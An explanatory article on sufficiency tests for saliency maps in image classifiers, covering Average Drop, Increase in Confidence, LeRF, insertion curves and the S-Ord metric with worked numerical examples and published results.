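# Sufficiency tests for saliency methods: do the features marked as positive keep the model's output on their own?

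## What does it mean for highlighted features to stand on their own?

A saliency method explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. When the input is a photograph, the parts are usually pixels, and software draws the scores over the picture as a heatmap, called a saliency map. A sufficiency test is one way to check the map. The tester keeps the parts of the input with high or positive scores, removes everything else, and runs the model again to see whether it still produces the output.

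Researchers need such checks because saliency methods contradict each other. *Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) opens with a photograph of a dog and a woman, which a neural network correctly labels "dog". Two well-known methods give different heatmaps for the photograph. Wang and colleagues ask whether the network used the woman to classify the dog, and which heatmap a reader should trust. They argue that comparing the two by eye is of limited help because people often disagree about what they see.

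### One picture and its scores

Their other opening example is a photograph of a duck. VGG16, a 2014 image classifier with 1,000 categories, labels it "duck" with a confidence of 0.99. Wang and colleagues ran seven saliency methods on this prediction. One highlighted the pool, and they suspected that this was misleading because the model would probably not output "duck" given the pool alone. A sufficiency test measures what the model outputs when given only the highlighted features.

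A heatmap shows attribution scores, which Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A network takes an input x of N numbers and returns one output for each class it can recognise. For a chosen class c, an attribution method returns N scores, one for the contribution of each input number to the output for c. By convention, red marks the features that raise this output and blue marks those that suppress it.

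A saliency map depends on the class c, as well as on the picture, the model and the method. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a picture containing a cat and a dog. The heatmap for the class "tiger cat" covers only the cat, and the heatmap for "boxer" covers only the dog.

A positive score means that, according to the method, the presence of the feature supported class c, and a negative score means that its presence lowered the model's confidence in c. Wang and colleagues treat this reading as common to all the methods, even though the scores themselves differ. Selvaraju and colleagues add that pixels with negative influence probably belong to other categories in the image, as the dog's pixels do when the class is "tiger cat". Their method, Grad-CAM, therefore discards negative values. It works on the network's last convolutional layer, where each pattern detector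 has a coarse grid (14 by 14 cells in VGG16) that still records where in the picture its pattern occurred. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the output for c responds to each detector, uses these responses as weights to add up the grids, and sets every negative cell in the sum to zero.

Some maps have no sign. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) plots the absolute value of the gradient of the output for c, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Such a map shows where the model is sensitive but cannot separate evidence for a duck from evidence against one, so Ancona and colleagues left it out of their comparison. Wang and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the pixel's value, which gives the map a sign.

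Multiplying the gradient by the input also changes what the score measures. Ancona and colleagues use the example of a forecast of capital in ten years, equal to 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10 whatever amounts are invested. If someone puts 1,000 into the first investment and 20 into the second, the products are 1,050 and 200, so the first supplies most of the capital even though each unit of the second grows far more. A sufficiency test concerns how much the features in this particular input contribute to the output, so the product matches it more closely than the gradient alone.

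The output for the chosen class is called the class score, but papers use this term for two different quantities. The first is the logit, an unbounded number that the network computes for each class. The second is a probability, often called confidence, like the duck's 0.99. The softmax function computes it by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model has two classes, with logits of 2 for "duck" and 0 for "goose", which gives "duck" a probability of 0.88. If the tester removes some pixels and the goose logit falls to −2 while the duck logit stays at 2, the probability of "duck" rises to 0.98, even though the picture contains no new evidence for a duck. In a sufficiency test, then, a probability can stay high for reasons that have little to do with the highlighted pixels. Simonyan and colleagues used logits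 when they generated images typical of a class, so that the procedure could not succeed merely by suppressing the other classes. Grad-CAM also starts from the logit.

### Removing part of an input

VGG16 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels and needs all 150,528 values, so a tester cannot cut the pool out of a picture of a duck and leave a hole. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a survey of 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, starts from the problem that most models need every feature to make any prediction. The same problem affects language models. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) notes that a tester often cannot literally delete pixels from an image or omit words from a tokenised sequence.

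So removal means replacement. The tester chooses a baseline, a stand-in value such as black, mid-grey or a special placeholder token, and writes it into every position that is to go. Covert and colleagues express the operation as

F(x_S) = f(x_S, r)

where f is the model, S is the set of features to keep, x_S is those features at their original values, and r supplies the baseline values everywhere else. They also set a condition that makes "removed" precise. The result may depend only on the features in S, so two photographs that agree on the pixels in S and differ everywhere else must produce the same output.

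A few methods avoid replacement values by training a separate model for every subset of features. That doesn't work for a sufficiency test, because the output then comes from a different model than the one being explained. Replacing features keeps the original model, but the model still processes the replacement, such as a black patch, which can change the output by itself.

The baseline also gives attribution scores a reference point. Integrated Gradients, one of the seven methods that Wang and colleagues tried, averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline input to the real one, and its scores always add up to the difference between the two inputs' class scores. This guarantee covers only the total over all features. As Wang and colleagues note, the scores of a subset need not match an equal change in the output. The positively scored pixels may therefore not produce their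 share of the class score when presented alone. Because a neural network's output is not a sum of separate pixel effects, a tester has to run the model on a subset to find out what it does alone.

### Necessary and sufficient

Wang and colleagues took the vocabulary for these tests from logic. A condition is necessary for a statement if the statement cannot be true without it, and sufficient if it guarantees that the statement is true. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) gives the examples that air is necessary for human life and being a mammal is sufficient for having a spine. Air alone does not keep a person alive, and fish have spines without being mammals, so a condition can be necessary or sufficient without being both.

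In the statement "A and B", both conditions are necessary, because the statement is false if either one is false. Wang and colleagues then consider a harder statement, "(A and B) or (C and D)". Here no single condition is necessary, since C and D can make the statement true when A is false. No single condition is sufficient either, because A needs B. But A and B together are sufficient, and so are C and D.

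Suppose all four conditions hold, and treat them as the features of an input. Keeping or removing different sets of them gives the following results.

| Set S | Statement with only S kept | Statement with S removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | false | true |
| A, B | true | true |
| A, C | false | false |
| A, B, C | true | false |

In the statement "(A and B) or (C and D)", A and B pass the sufficiency test, but removing them doesn't make the statement false because C and D are still there. Removing A and C does make it false, but keeping only those two doesn't make it true. A map that highlighted A and C would therefore look excellent in a test that only removed the highlighted features.

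Saliency methods usually rank features, so Wang and colleagues extended sufficiency and necessity from sets to orderings. An ordering is better for sufficiency if it takes fewer conditions from the top of the list to make the statement true, and better for necessity if removing fewer from the top makes it false. The order A, B, C, D makes the statement true after two conditions and false after three are removed. The order A, C, B, D makes it true after three and false after two are removed, so the first order is better for sufficiency and the second for necessity.

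The same statement shows how a saliency method can fail when it scores features one at a time. Ancona and colleagues describe a simple such method, which sets a single feature to zero and records how far the class score falls. Suppose a model outputs 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, and all four conditions hold for the input. Removing any one feature leaves the output at 1, so every feature gets a score of 0 and the heatmap is blank, although the output depends only on these four features. Wang and colleagues studied only methods that rate pixels individually and give no information about how pixels work together, which makes a test on whole groups of pixels more useful.

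The logical idea of sufficiency applies only loosely to neural networks. A logical condition is either true or false, but a pixel has no clear state of absence. Wang and colleagues call the baseline an "imperfect analogy" for absence, though every perturbation measure they discuss relies on a baseline. A class score can also fall by a little or a lot, so sufficiency in a model is a matter of degree.

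### Two groups of measures

Wang and colleagues used these notions to classify the existing measures for judging saliency maps. The most common ones alter pixels and record the effect on the class score. Under these measures, a map is good if altering its highly scored pixels lowers the class score more than altering the others does. Wang and colleagues classed these as measures of necessity. In their view, such measures show only part of what a map can get right, and the literature had not yet fully discussed the counterpart for sufficiency.

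They described that counterpart as a demand that "positively attributed features should stand on their own independently of non-important features". They gave two existing measures as examples, Average Drop and LeRF. Average Drop measures how much confidence the model loses when it receives only the highlighted region. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) used it to compare its heatmaps with those of Grad-CAM. LeRF ("least relevant features first") removes the features with the lowest scores first, and Wang and colleagues credit it to Ancona and colleagues.

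An earlier version of this idea came from Dabkowski and Gal, who in 2017 looked for the smallest region of an image that is enough for a classification and the smallest region whose removal prevents it. Wang and colleagues cite this work as part of their motivation but object that it marks regions without scoring the features inside them. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) cites the same two regions when it discusses the duality between sufficiency and necessity.

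Most saliency methods score each pixel while the rest of the image is in place, but highlighted features stand on their own only if they keep the model's output after the rest is removed. The removed features include those with negative scores, and removing them can raise the class score above its original value. For example, a model that computes 3a + 2b − c outputs 4 when all three inputs equal 1, and 5 once c is set to zero. The cutoff between kept and removed features is also a choice. Wang and colleagues keep every positively attributed feature, while Sridhar and colleagues keep the k highest-scoring features for some chosen k. The same heatmap can therefore give two different sets S.

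Once S is fixed, each test is a comparison between two runs of the model, where f(x) is the class score on the full input:

- Sufficiency test: f(x) against f(x keeping only S)
- Necessity test: f(x) against f(x without S)

In both tests, Sridhar and colleagues subtract the model's output on the second run from its output on the first, using the class that the model predicts for the full input. In the sufficiency test, a difference near zero is good because the kept features have preserved the prediction. In the necessity test, a large difference shows that the model relied on the removed features. Sridhar and colleagues call the difference in the sufficiency test "sufficiency", so a lower sufficiency value means a better map. They call the difference in the necessity test "sensitivity" and note that it is also called "comprehensiveness".

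## How does a test work that shows the model only the highlighted region?

A widely used version of the sufficiency comparison comes from Aditya Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who built *Grad-CAM++* as a modification of Grad-CAM and wanted evidence that its heatmaps were better. Unlike Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ counts only the positive responses of the class score to each pattern detector and gives each grid cell its own weight, so that a small object, or a second object of the same kind, still shows up on the map. Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave the highlighted part of each picture back to the network because they thought the usual ways of judging such maps, asking people which they preferred or measuring overlap with a box around the object, need not reflect what drove the network's decision.

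### From heatmap to explanation map

The test starts with a picture I and the class c that the network predicts for it, with confidence Y. The saliency method produces its coarse grid of scores for c, and software enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. The tester then multiplies the picture by the enlarged heatmap L, pixel by pixel:

E = L ∘ I

Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the product, E, the explanation map. The tester runs the same network on E and records O, its new confidence in class c.

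Testers usually rescale the heatmap to run from 0 to 1. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, do this by subtracting the map's lowest value and dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest values. Each pixel of the image is then multiplied by its score, so a pixel with a score of 1 keeps its full value, one with 0.5 keeps half, and one with 0 becomes zero. The network receives an image in which the weakly scored areas have faded, often without a sharp edge between kept and removed areas.

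Chattopadhyay and colleagues expected every map to lower the model's confidence somewhat, because the fading also removes context. They hypothesized that a better map would lower it less by keeping more of what the network relied on, whether the object or its surroundings.

### Three percentages

They summarised the results in three numbers. With N pictures, and with Y_i and O_i for the confidence on the full picture i and on its explanation map, the first two are:

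Average Drop % = (100 / N) × Σ max(0, Y_i − O_i) / Y_i

% Increase in Confidence = (100 / N) × (number of pictures with O_i > Y_i)

Their own example for Average Drop is a network that is 0.8 confident on the full picture and 0.4 confident on the explanation map, which makes a drop of 50%. Win % compares two methods on the same pictures. It is the share of pictures on which one method's explanation map loses less confidence than the other's. A good method has a low Average Drop and a high value on the other two. (The formula for Average Drop in the paper lacks the division by N, but the text says that they averaged over the dataset, and *TAME* (2023), which uses the same measure, includes the division.)

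Suppose a test has three pictures. Confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4 on the first, falls from 0.2 to 0.1 on the second and rises from 0.5 to 0.6 on the third. The two falls count as 50% each, although the first is a fall of 0.4 and the second a fall of 0.1. The rise counts as a drop of zero because the formula takes the larger of 0 and the difference. Average Drop is therefore 33%, and Increase in Confidence is also 33%. If the formula let the rise offset the falls, Average Drop would be 27%.

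Lerma and Lucas argue that averaging percentages like this can lead to wrong results. To compare two methods, they divide the model's confidence on one method's explanation map by its confidence on the other's for each picture, then take the geometric mean of the ratios. If the ratio is 0.5 on one picture and 2 on another, the geometric mean is 1, a tie. The ordinary average is 1.25, which would make the first method look better, and swapping the methods would make the second look better by the same amount.

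### Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM

Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran the test on three image classifiers and two collections of photographs: ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and PASCAL VOC 2007, which is smaller. For PASCAL VOC 2007, they first fine-tuned VGG16 on the collection's training images. The table lists the Grad-CAM++ value first and the Grad-CAM value second.

| Network and pictures | Average Drop % (lower is better) | Increase in Confidence % (higher is better) | Win % (higher is better) |
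|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 36.84 / 46.56 | 17.05 / 13.42 | 70.72 / 29.28 |
| VGG16, VOC 2007 | 19.53 / 28.54 | 18.96 / 21.43 | 61.47 / 39.44 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 62.75 / 82.86 | 8.24 / 3.16 | 86.56 / 13.44 |
| AlexNet, VOC 2007 | 29.16 / 45.82 | 19.76 / 14.38 | 72.79 / 27.21 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 28.90 / 30.36 | 22.16 / 22.11 | 60.51 / 39.49 |
| ResNet-50, VOC 2007 | 16.19 / 20.86 | 19.52 / 21.99 | 58.61 / 41.39 |

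On ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ led on all three measures, though for ResNet-50 its lead on Increase in Confidence was only 0.05 points. On VOC 2007, Grad-CAM had the better Increase in Confidence for both VGG16 and ResNet-50. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not mention this and write that the VGG16 result "once again supports the superior performance of Grad-CAM++". The two Win percentages for VGG16 on VOC 2007 add up to 100.91, but shares of the same pictures cannot total more than 100, so at least one of them is a misprint.

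A method can do better on Average Drop and worse on Increase in Confidence because Average Drop depends on the pictures where confidence falls, and Increase in Confidence on those where it rises. Suppose one method lowers the confidence by 10% on every picture, and another lowers it by 40% on half of the pictures but raises it on the other half. The first method has the better Average Drop (10% against 20%) but the worse Increase in Confidence (0% against 50%). A tight heatmap could easily behave like the second method, since it cuts away distracting objects in some pictures and part of the right object in others. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that Grad-CAM often misses part of the object, but they did not test whether this explains the VOC result.

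Recent papers still report both measures, and the two still rank methods differently. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), a new method called ADAPT-CAM scores best on both for ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, but the runner-up differs. On Average Drop it is RISE, with 20.17% to ADAPT-CAM's 19.17%, and on Increase in Confidence it is Attention Rollout, with 32.10% to ADAPT-CAM's 38.65%.

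The comparison may be unfair because a map that leaves more of the picture visible should lower the model's confidence less. To check this, Chattopadhyay and colleagues stopped fading the picture and kept only the pixels above a given quantile of each map's own scores, so that both methods kept about the same share of the picture. At every quantile they tried, the model kept at least as much confidence with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM, which is better evidence for Grad-CAM++'s ranking of pixels than the faded pictures provide.

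To see which part of their method mattered, they also let negative responses back into the weights and reran VGG16 on VOC 2007. Average Drop rose to 32.43%, worse than Grad-CAM's 28.54%, and Grad-CAM had the smaller drop on 73.91% of the pictures. Lerma and Lucas computed the cell weights of Grad-CAM++ on 10,000 photographs and found that nearly all were close to 0.5, so the weighting hardly changed anything. They then built a plain Grad-CAM that uses only positive responses. On the 4,219 photographs where VGG16 gave the right class more than 0.5 confidence, this version retained 1.16 times as much confidence as ordinary Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM++ retained 1.24 times as much. With heatmaps computed from probabilities instead of logits, the figures were 1.25 and 1.27. Most of the measured advantage therefore came from dropping the negative responses.

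Average Drop percentages are worth comparing only within the same run. In the table, Average Drop on ImageNet runs from 28.90% for ResNet-50 to 82.86% for AlexNet, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues noticed that it is lower for more accurate networks. It also varies between studies of the same network. For Grad-CAM on VGG16, they report 46.56%, while *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) reports 66.42%. *SS-CAM* (Wang, Naidu and colleagues, 2020) used 2,000 ImageNet pictures and found no lead for Grad-CAM++, with 89.69% for Grad-CAM and 89.76% for Grad-CAM++. All six methods in that comparison lost between 89% and 91% of the model's confidence, which leaves the test very little room to separate good maps from bad ones.

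### Features that count against the class

Both measures must handle images for which the model's confidence rises when only the highlighted region is shown. For example, in the model f = 3a + 2b − c, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, leaving out c raises the score from 4 to 5.

| Features kept | Score | Average Drop | Counts as an increase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 25% | no |
| a, b | 5 | 0% | yes |
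| a, b, c | 4 | 0% | no |

Average Drop gives the same perfect result to the map that correctly leaves out c and the map that highlights everything, but Increase in Confidence separates them. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) interprets the drop as a measure of how much positive attribution a map has captured, and the increase as a measure of how much negative attribution it has discarded. This reading is correct for a model that adds up separate contributions. Win % also favours the map that leaves out c if the tester compares the raw changes in score (a gain of 1 against no change). If the tester sets rises to zero first, the two maps tie.

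The softmax function can also raise the model's confidence when part of the picture is hidden. Suppose a picture shows two objects, and a two-class model computes each class's logit from a separate region, giving 2 for the target and 1 for the rival. The confidence in the target is 0.73. Hiding the rival's region lowers the rival's logit to 0, which raises the confidence in the target to 0.88 even though the target's logit stays at 2.

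The rival's region contributed nothing to the target's logit, so a saliency method that explains the logit should score it at zero. But leaving that region out raises the confidence by a fifth, which is a 0% drop under Average Drop and a success under Increase in Confidence. The target's logit is 2 both times, so a test that recorded logits instead would have shown no change.

This matters more when the map is also missing part of the target. Suppose the explanation map hides the rival and 40% of the target's evidence, so that the target's logit falls from 2 to 1.2. The confidence is then 0.77, still above the original 0.73, so the map gets a perfect Average Drop and counts as an increase. Even a map that lost half of the target's evidence would have a drop of zero, since logits of 1 and 0 give the same confidence as logits of 2 and 1. A tester who records both the logit and the confidence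 can catch such cases.

*Finer-CAM* (2025) raises a related problem, which is that most measures consider only confidence in the target class and ignore similar classes. It masks the highlighted pixels and subtracts the drop in confidence for the most similar class from the drop for the target. This is a necessity test, but the same subtraction would be useful when the tester keeps the highlighted pixels, because it would show whether they support the target in particular or also support similar classes.

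### Should the output match or exceed the original?

Confidence often rises when the model sees only the highlighted region. In *DD-CAM* (2026), which searches for a smallest set of a network's internal units that preserves the decision, confidence rose on 60% of the pictures for vision transformers. So it matters in practice whether "keep the output" means that the score from the kept features should match the original or be at least as high.

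Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced Increase in Confidence because they expected a good map to remove distracting context from some pictures, so they treated a rise in confidence as a merit. The opposite view is that a saliency map explains one particular output. If the model was 0.73 confident because the picture contained a rival object, that object is part of the reason for the 0.73, and a map that yields 0.88 explains a prediction the model did not make. The sufficiency value of Sridhar and colleagues is ambiguous here because it turns negative when the kept features outscore the full input. Lower values should be better, but a negative value also moves away from zero, where the kept features give the same score as the full input.

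In logic, a sufficient condition only has to be enough, so a surplus counts neither for nor against it. Average Drop fits this meaning best because it counts every rise in confidence as a drop of zero. The ordering score that Wang and colleagues proposed for sufficiency also clips rises. Increase in Confidence instead measures whether the map left out parts of the picture that were lowering the model's confidence in the class. It is also crude, because a rise from 0.80 to 0.81 counts as much as one from 0.50 to 0.90, and a picture that already has a confidence of 0.99, like the duck, has almost no room to rise.

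Average Gain, a newer measure, takes the size of the rise into account. *There is More to Attention* (2025) describes it as the symmetric counterpart of Average Drop. *JAFAR* (2025) defines the gain as the rise in confidence divided by the largest possible rise, which is 1 minus the original confidence. In the example with two objects, the confidence rose by 0.15 out of a possible 0.27, a gain of 56%. But the division inflates tiny rises when the original confidence is close to 1, so a rise from 0.990 to 0.995 is a gain of 50%.

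### Measures with the sign built in

Average Drop was made for Grad-CAM heatmaps, from which negative values have already been removed. For maps that do have negative scores, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) uses tests that take the sign into account. The paper compares explanation methods for models made of decision trees, which predict from tables of data such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Eighteen of its 21 measures keep or remove features according to the sign or size of their scores.

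In the "keep positive" measure of Lundberg and colleagues, the tester ranks one patient's features by score, keeps the most positive ones at their real values and sets all the others to their average in the data. The tester repeats this for eleven fractions of features and plots the model's output against the fraction kept. Features with a negative score stay at their average even at the largest fraction. A higher curve means a better explanation, and the area under it summarizes the curve as a single number. Lundberg and colleagues averaged the curves over 100 patients or other cases, for each of ten models trained on different splits of the data.

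With f = 3a + 2b − c, a baseline of 0 and the features restored one at a time, a correct map produces the outputs 0, 3, 5 and 5, because c stays out. Their average is 3.25, which can be used in place of the area. A map that wrongly gives c a small positive score produces 0, 3, 5 and 4, an average of 3. A map with the right signs but with b ranked above a produces 0, 2, 5 and 5, which also averages 3. The measure therefore penalises both a wrong sign and a wrong order, whereas Average Drop with all the positive features kept would give 0% to all three maps. It also scores exceeding the original output higher than matching it, since an output of 5 raises the average more than the original 4 would.

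The "keep negative" test keeps the features with the most negative scores and measures how well the map has found the features that lowered the output. In the example, keeping c alone gives −1. Lundberg and colleagues also have a "keep absolute" measure, which ranks features by the absolute size of their scores. Keeping features with large positive and large negative scores together does not push the output in any known direction, so they recorded the model's accuracy instead of its output. A good map should let the model reach a high accuracy with only a few features.

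In a sufficiency test, "keep positive" measures whether the features a saliency map marks as positive support the output. "Keep absolute" is closer to a test of whether a few features, for and against the output, are enough for the model to perform its task. Only "keep absolute" works for a saliency map without signs, such as a plot of absolute gradients.

### Choosing which features to keep

Whether to keep pixels whole or fade them is a separate choice from the measure, and it can change the result as much as the saliency method does. Some tests still use soft masks. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, scales each map to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the picture before computing the drop and the share of increases. A soft mask needs no cutoff, so the tester never decides which features are in the set S. A pixel at 40% of its brightness, for example, is partly kept and partly removed.

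As a result, the outcome depends on the values of the scores as well as their order. Suppose two maps for f = 3a + 2b − c both give feature a a score of 1 and feature c a score of 0. If one map gives b a score of 0.8, the masked output is 3 + 1.6 = 4.6, which is above the original 4, so there is no drop. If the other gives b 0.4, the masked output is 3 + 0.8 = 3.8, a drop of 5%. The maps rank the features in the same order but get different results because one gives b a lower score. This may affect the comparison between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM, since Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that Grad-CAM's maps generally have lower intensities.

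The tester picks a threshold, keeps the pixels that score above it and removes the others. The same threshold can keep very different amounts of two pictures. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the thresholded area with boxes around the objects in VOC 2012. At a threshold of 0, the average overlap was 0.34 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.33 for Grad-CAM. At 0.5, it was 0.28 and 0.16. They attributed the widening gap to Grad-CAM's lower intensities, which make objects drop out of the map sooner as the threshold rises. Wang and colleagues keep every positively attributed feature, which is the same as a threshold of zero. Zero is a natural cutoff, but a method that gives most pixels a slightly positive score will keep most of the picture and pass the test easily. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* exploits this kind of weakness with a deliberately useless map,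 Fake-CAM.

Top-k selection instead keeps a fixed number of pixels. *Integrated Grad-CAM* keeps the 15% with the highest scores, which is about 7,500 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture. *TAME* makes the share adjustable and uses it to test how well a map orders the pixels by importance, and it notes that a smaller share makes the test much harder. Since every map keeps the same number of pixels, a method can't gain by highlighting more. The drawback is that k is the same for every picture, whatever it contains. In f = 3a + 2b − c, the same correct map has a drop of 25% at k = 1, an increase at k = 2 and neither at k = 3, where c has to be included. A 15% share may cut off most of a whale that fills the frame, and it may leave plenty of background around a distant bird. Reporting results for several shares, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues did in their check on size, shows how far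 the result depends on k.

The choice of mask can even reverse the meaning of the measure. In *Multi-Head Explainer* (2025), Average Drop is the confidence a model loses after the tester removes the highlighted region, so it is a necessity test with the same formula. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), which studies networks that analyse faces, multiplies each picture by an inverted heatmap that darkens the relevant features, so a high Average Drop and a low Increase in Confidence are good results. A reader who compares tables from different papers has to check which part of the picture the network was shown to know whether a high or low score is better.

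## How does a test work that removes or restores features in order?

Average Drop runs the model on one masked picture per map, so it can't show whether the map ranked the kept features correctly. A tester could keep fewer features, but then which method scores best may depend on how many are kept. Ancona and colleagues found this when they compared two attribution methods on an image of a handwritten zero. They set pixels to zero one at a time, starting with the highest scores. At first the output fell faster for the method that scores each pixel by removing it alone, but after about 20 pixels it had fallen further for Integrated Gradients. Which method a tester preferred would therefore have depended on whether the test stopped at ten pixels or thirty.

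Ordered tests avoid this choice by running the model at every cutoff and summing up the whole curve.

### Removing the lowest scores first

LeRF (least relevant first) starts from the full input and works upwards from the bottom of the ranking:

1. Sort the features by their attribution score for the chosen class.
2. Run the model on the full input and record the class score.
3. Replace the lowest-scored remaining feature with its baseline value, run the model again and record the class score.
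4. Repeat step 3 until every feature is at its baseline.
5. Plot the class scores against the share of features removed, and take the area under the curve.

A larger area is better because it means the class score stayed high while the tester removed the features that the map ranked as unimportant. For f = 3a + 2b − c, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, a map that ranks the features a, b, c from most to least important produces the outputs 4, 5, 3 and 0. Their average, which can stand in for the area, is 3. A map that ranks them b, a, c produces 4, 5, 2 and 0, with an average of 2.75. The two curves differ only where one feature is left, which the single mask did not test.

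The output in this example rises before it falls because the first feature removed, c, counts against the class. Ancona and colleagues saw the same rise when they removed the pixels with negative scores from their handwritten zero. A LeRF curve that rises above its starting point therefore suggests that the map identifies evidence against the class.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) defined and named LeRF in the appendix of *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, as the reverse of removing the most relevant regions first (MoRF). Wang and colleagues credit LeRF to Ancona and colleagues, but Ancona and colleagues present their own procedure, which removes pixels from either end of the ranking, as a variation on the 2015 method. Samek and colleagues expected the class score to stay close to its original value for most of a LeRF run and to drop quickly near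 the end. They used LeRF mainly to choose between ways of erasing part of a picture. They reasoned that a good way of erasing should destroy the class when applied to relevant regions and leave it intact when applied to irrelevant ones, so they looked for a large area between the MoRF and LeRF curves.

Few testers remove pixels one by one, because each step needs another run of the model. Samek and colleagues removed blocks of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the picture, and stopped after 100. Because they filled the blocks with random colours, they repeated every run ten times. Two sets of experiments on 5,040 pictures each still took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

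### Restoring the highest scores first

To draw an insertion curve, the tester starts from a baseline image, restores the pixels in order of importance, and plots the probability of the class as the picture fills in. *RISE* (2018), which introduced a saliency method of the same name, proposed this curve together with a deletion curve, which removes the top-scored pixels first. *RISE* describes insertion as measuring how well the pixels can "synthesize" an image. A larger area under the insertion curve is better because it means a few top-scored pixels were enough to raise the probability. *RISE* recommends both curves because, like Average Drop, they need no human judges.

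LeRF and insertion record the same numbers in opposite order, provided that both use the same baseline. Let T_i be the i features with the highest scores, out of N. After i steps, insertion has restored T_i and left everything else at the baseline r. After j steps, LeRF has replaced the j lowest-scored features with r, which leaves exactly T_(N−j). So

LeRF after j steps = f(x_T, r) with T = T_(N−j) = insertion after N − j steps

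For f = 3a + 2b − c, inserting the features in the order a, b, c gives outputs of 0, 3, 5 and 4. LeRF removes them in the opposite order and gives 4, 5, 3 and 0. The second sequence is the first reversed, so both have the same average and the same area under the curve, and reporting both adds no evidence for a map beyond reporting one.

The two curves may not match if the set-ups differ. If the tester fills removed regions with fresh random colours, as Samek and colleagues did, the curves agree only on average. If the tester blurs regions instead, the result can depend on which neighbours are already blurred, because blurring mixes in some of the surrounding pixels.

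Stopping early limits a LeRF (least relevant first) run more than an insertion run. The 100 blocks that Samek and colleagues altered make up 15.7% of a picture. A LeRF run that stopped there would only cover cases where at least 84% of the picture was still visible, and nearly any map would do well. An insertion run of the same length covers the first 15.7% to be restored, which is the part of the curve that shows whether a few highlighted pixels are enough.

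Insertion areas also depend on the size of the input. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) compared several methods on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. RISE had areas of 0.978 on MNIST, 0.61 on CIFAR and 0.50 on ImageNet. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had areas of 0.979, 0.55 and 0.34. According to the survey, the areas fall because larger images need more inserted pixels before the model recognises them. The two methods were nearly equal on MNIST, but RISE had a much larger area on ImageNet, so a test on small images may fail to separate methods that differ considerably on large ones.

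The shape of the heatmap also affects the insertion score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) proposes a method that scores the cells of a grid laid over the picture, and tests it with different grid sizes on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Insertion improved as the grid size decreased. The paper attributes this to more spread-out maps, which bring back useful secondary information early on, and suggests that this is why RISE does so well on insertion. This seems plausible, since a network that receives scattered pixels on a black background has little to recognise, even if each pixel matters. Part of an insertion score may therefore reflect how smooth the map is. The paper prefers deletion for a different reason, which is that insertion starts from a black image, far from the picture being explained.

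Insertion can use any output that can be compared with the original as a single number, so it does not need a class probability. For example, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) applies it to models that draw boxes around objects and name them. The paper replaces the class score with the similarity between the detection being explained and the model's output for the partly hidden picture.

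### Sufficiency ordering

Wang and colleagues built a metric called sufficiency ordering, or S-Ord, which tracks the model's score as the tester adds important features to a baseline input. They point out that Average Drop measures only the final score, once the tester has put back all the highlighted pixels.

S-Ord uses only the M positively attributed features. The tester restores them to the baseline image one at a time, from the highest attribution score to the lowest, and records the class score R′_m after m features, from m = 0 to m = M. The tester lowers any class score above a cap to the cap, subtracts a reference value from each, and averages the M + 1 results to get S-Ord. A higher S-Ord is better.

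The published formula and its description disagree about the cap. According to the text, its purpose is to clip scores above the original output, f(x). The formula instead uses R′_M, the score after all the positive features are back:

S-Ord as printed = average over m of [min(R′_m, R′_M) − f(x)]

The copy of the workshop paper held by the US National Science Foundation, which funded the work, has the same formula as the preprint, so this is not a slip that Wang and colleagues corrected between versions. The subtraction looks odd too. Their matching score for necessity subtracts the score of the baseline image, f(x_b), and they plot 1 − S-Ord so that lower is better, which suits a score between 0 and 1. With f(x) subtracted, S-Ord is usually negative. The calculations below follow the verbal description and the pattern of the necessity score:

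S-Ord as described = average over m of [min(R′_m, f(x)) − f(x_b)]

Suppose a model computes f = 5a + 3b + 2c − 2d, with all four inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0 for each. Its output is 8 on the original input and 0 on the baseline. Two saliency maps give d a negative score, so the test leaves it out. One map ranks the remaining features a, b, c, and the other ranks them c, b, a.

| Features restored | Order a, b, c: output | After the cap | Order c, b, a: output | After the cap |
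|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| S-Ord | | 5.25 | | 3.75 |

Both maps end at the same output, and a test with one mask would give them the same result. S-Ord separates them because the output reaches 8 after two features with the first map and only after all three with the second.

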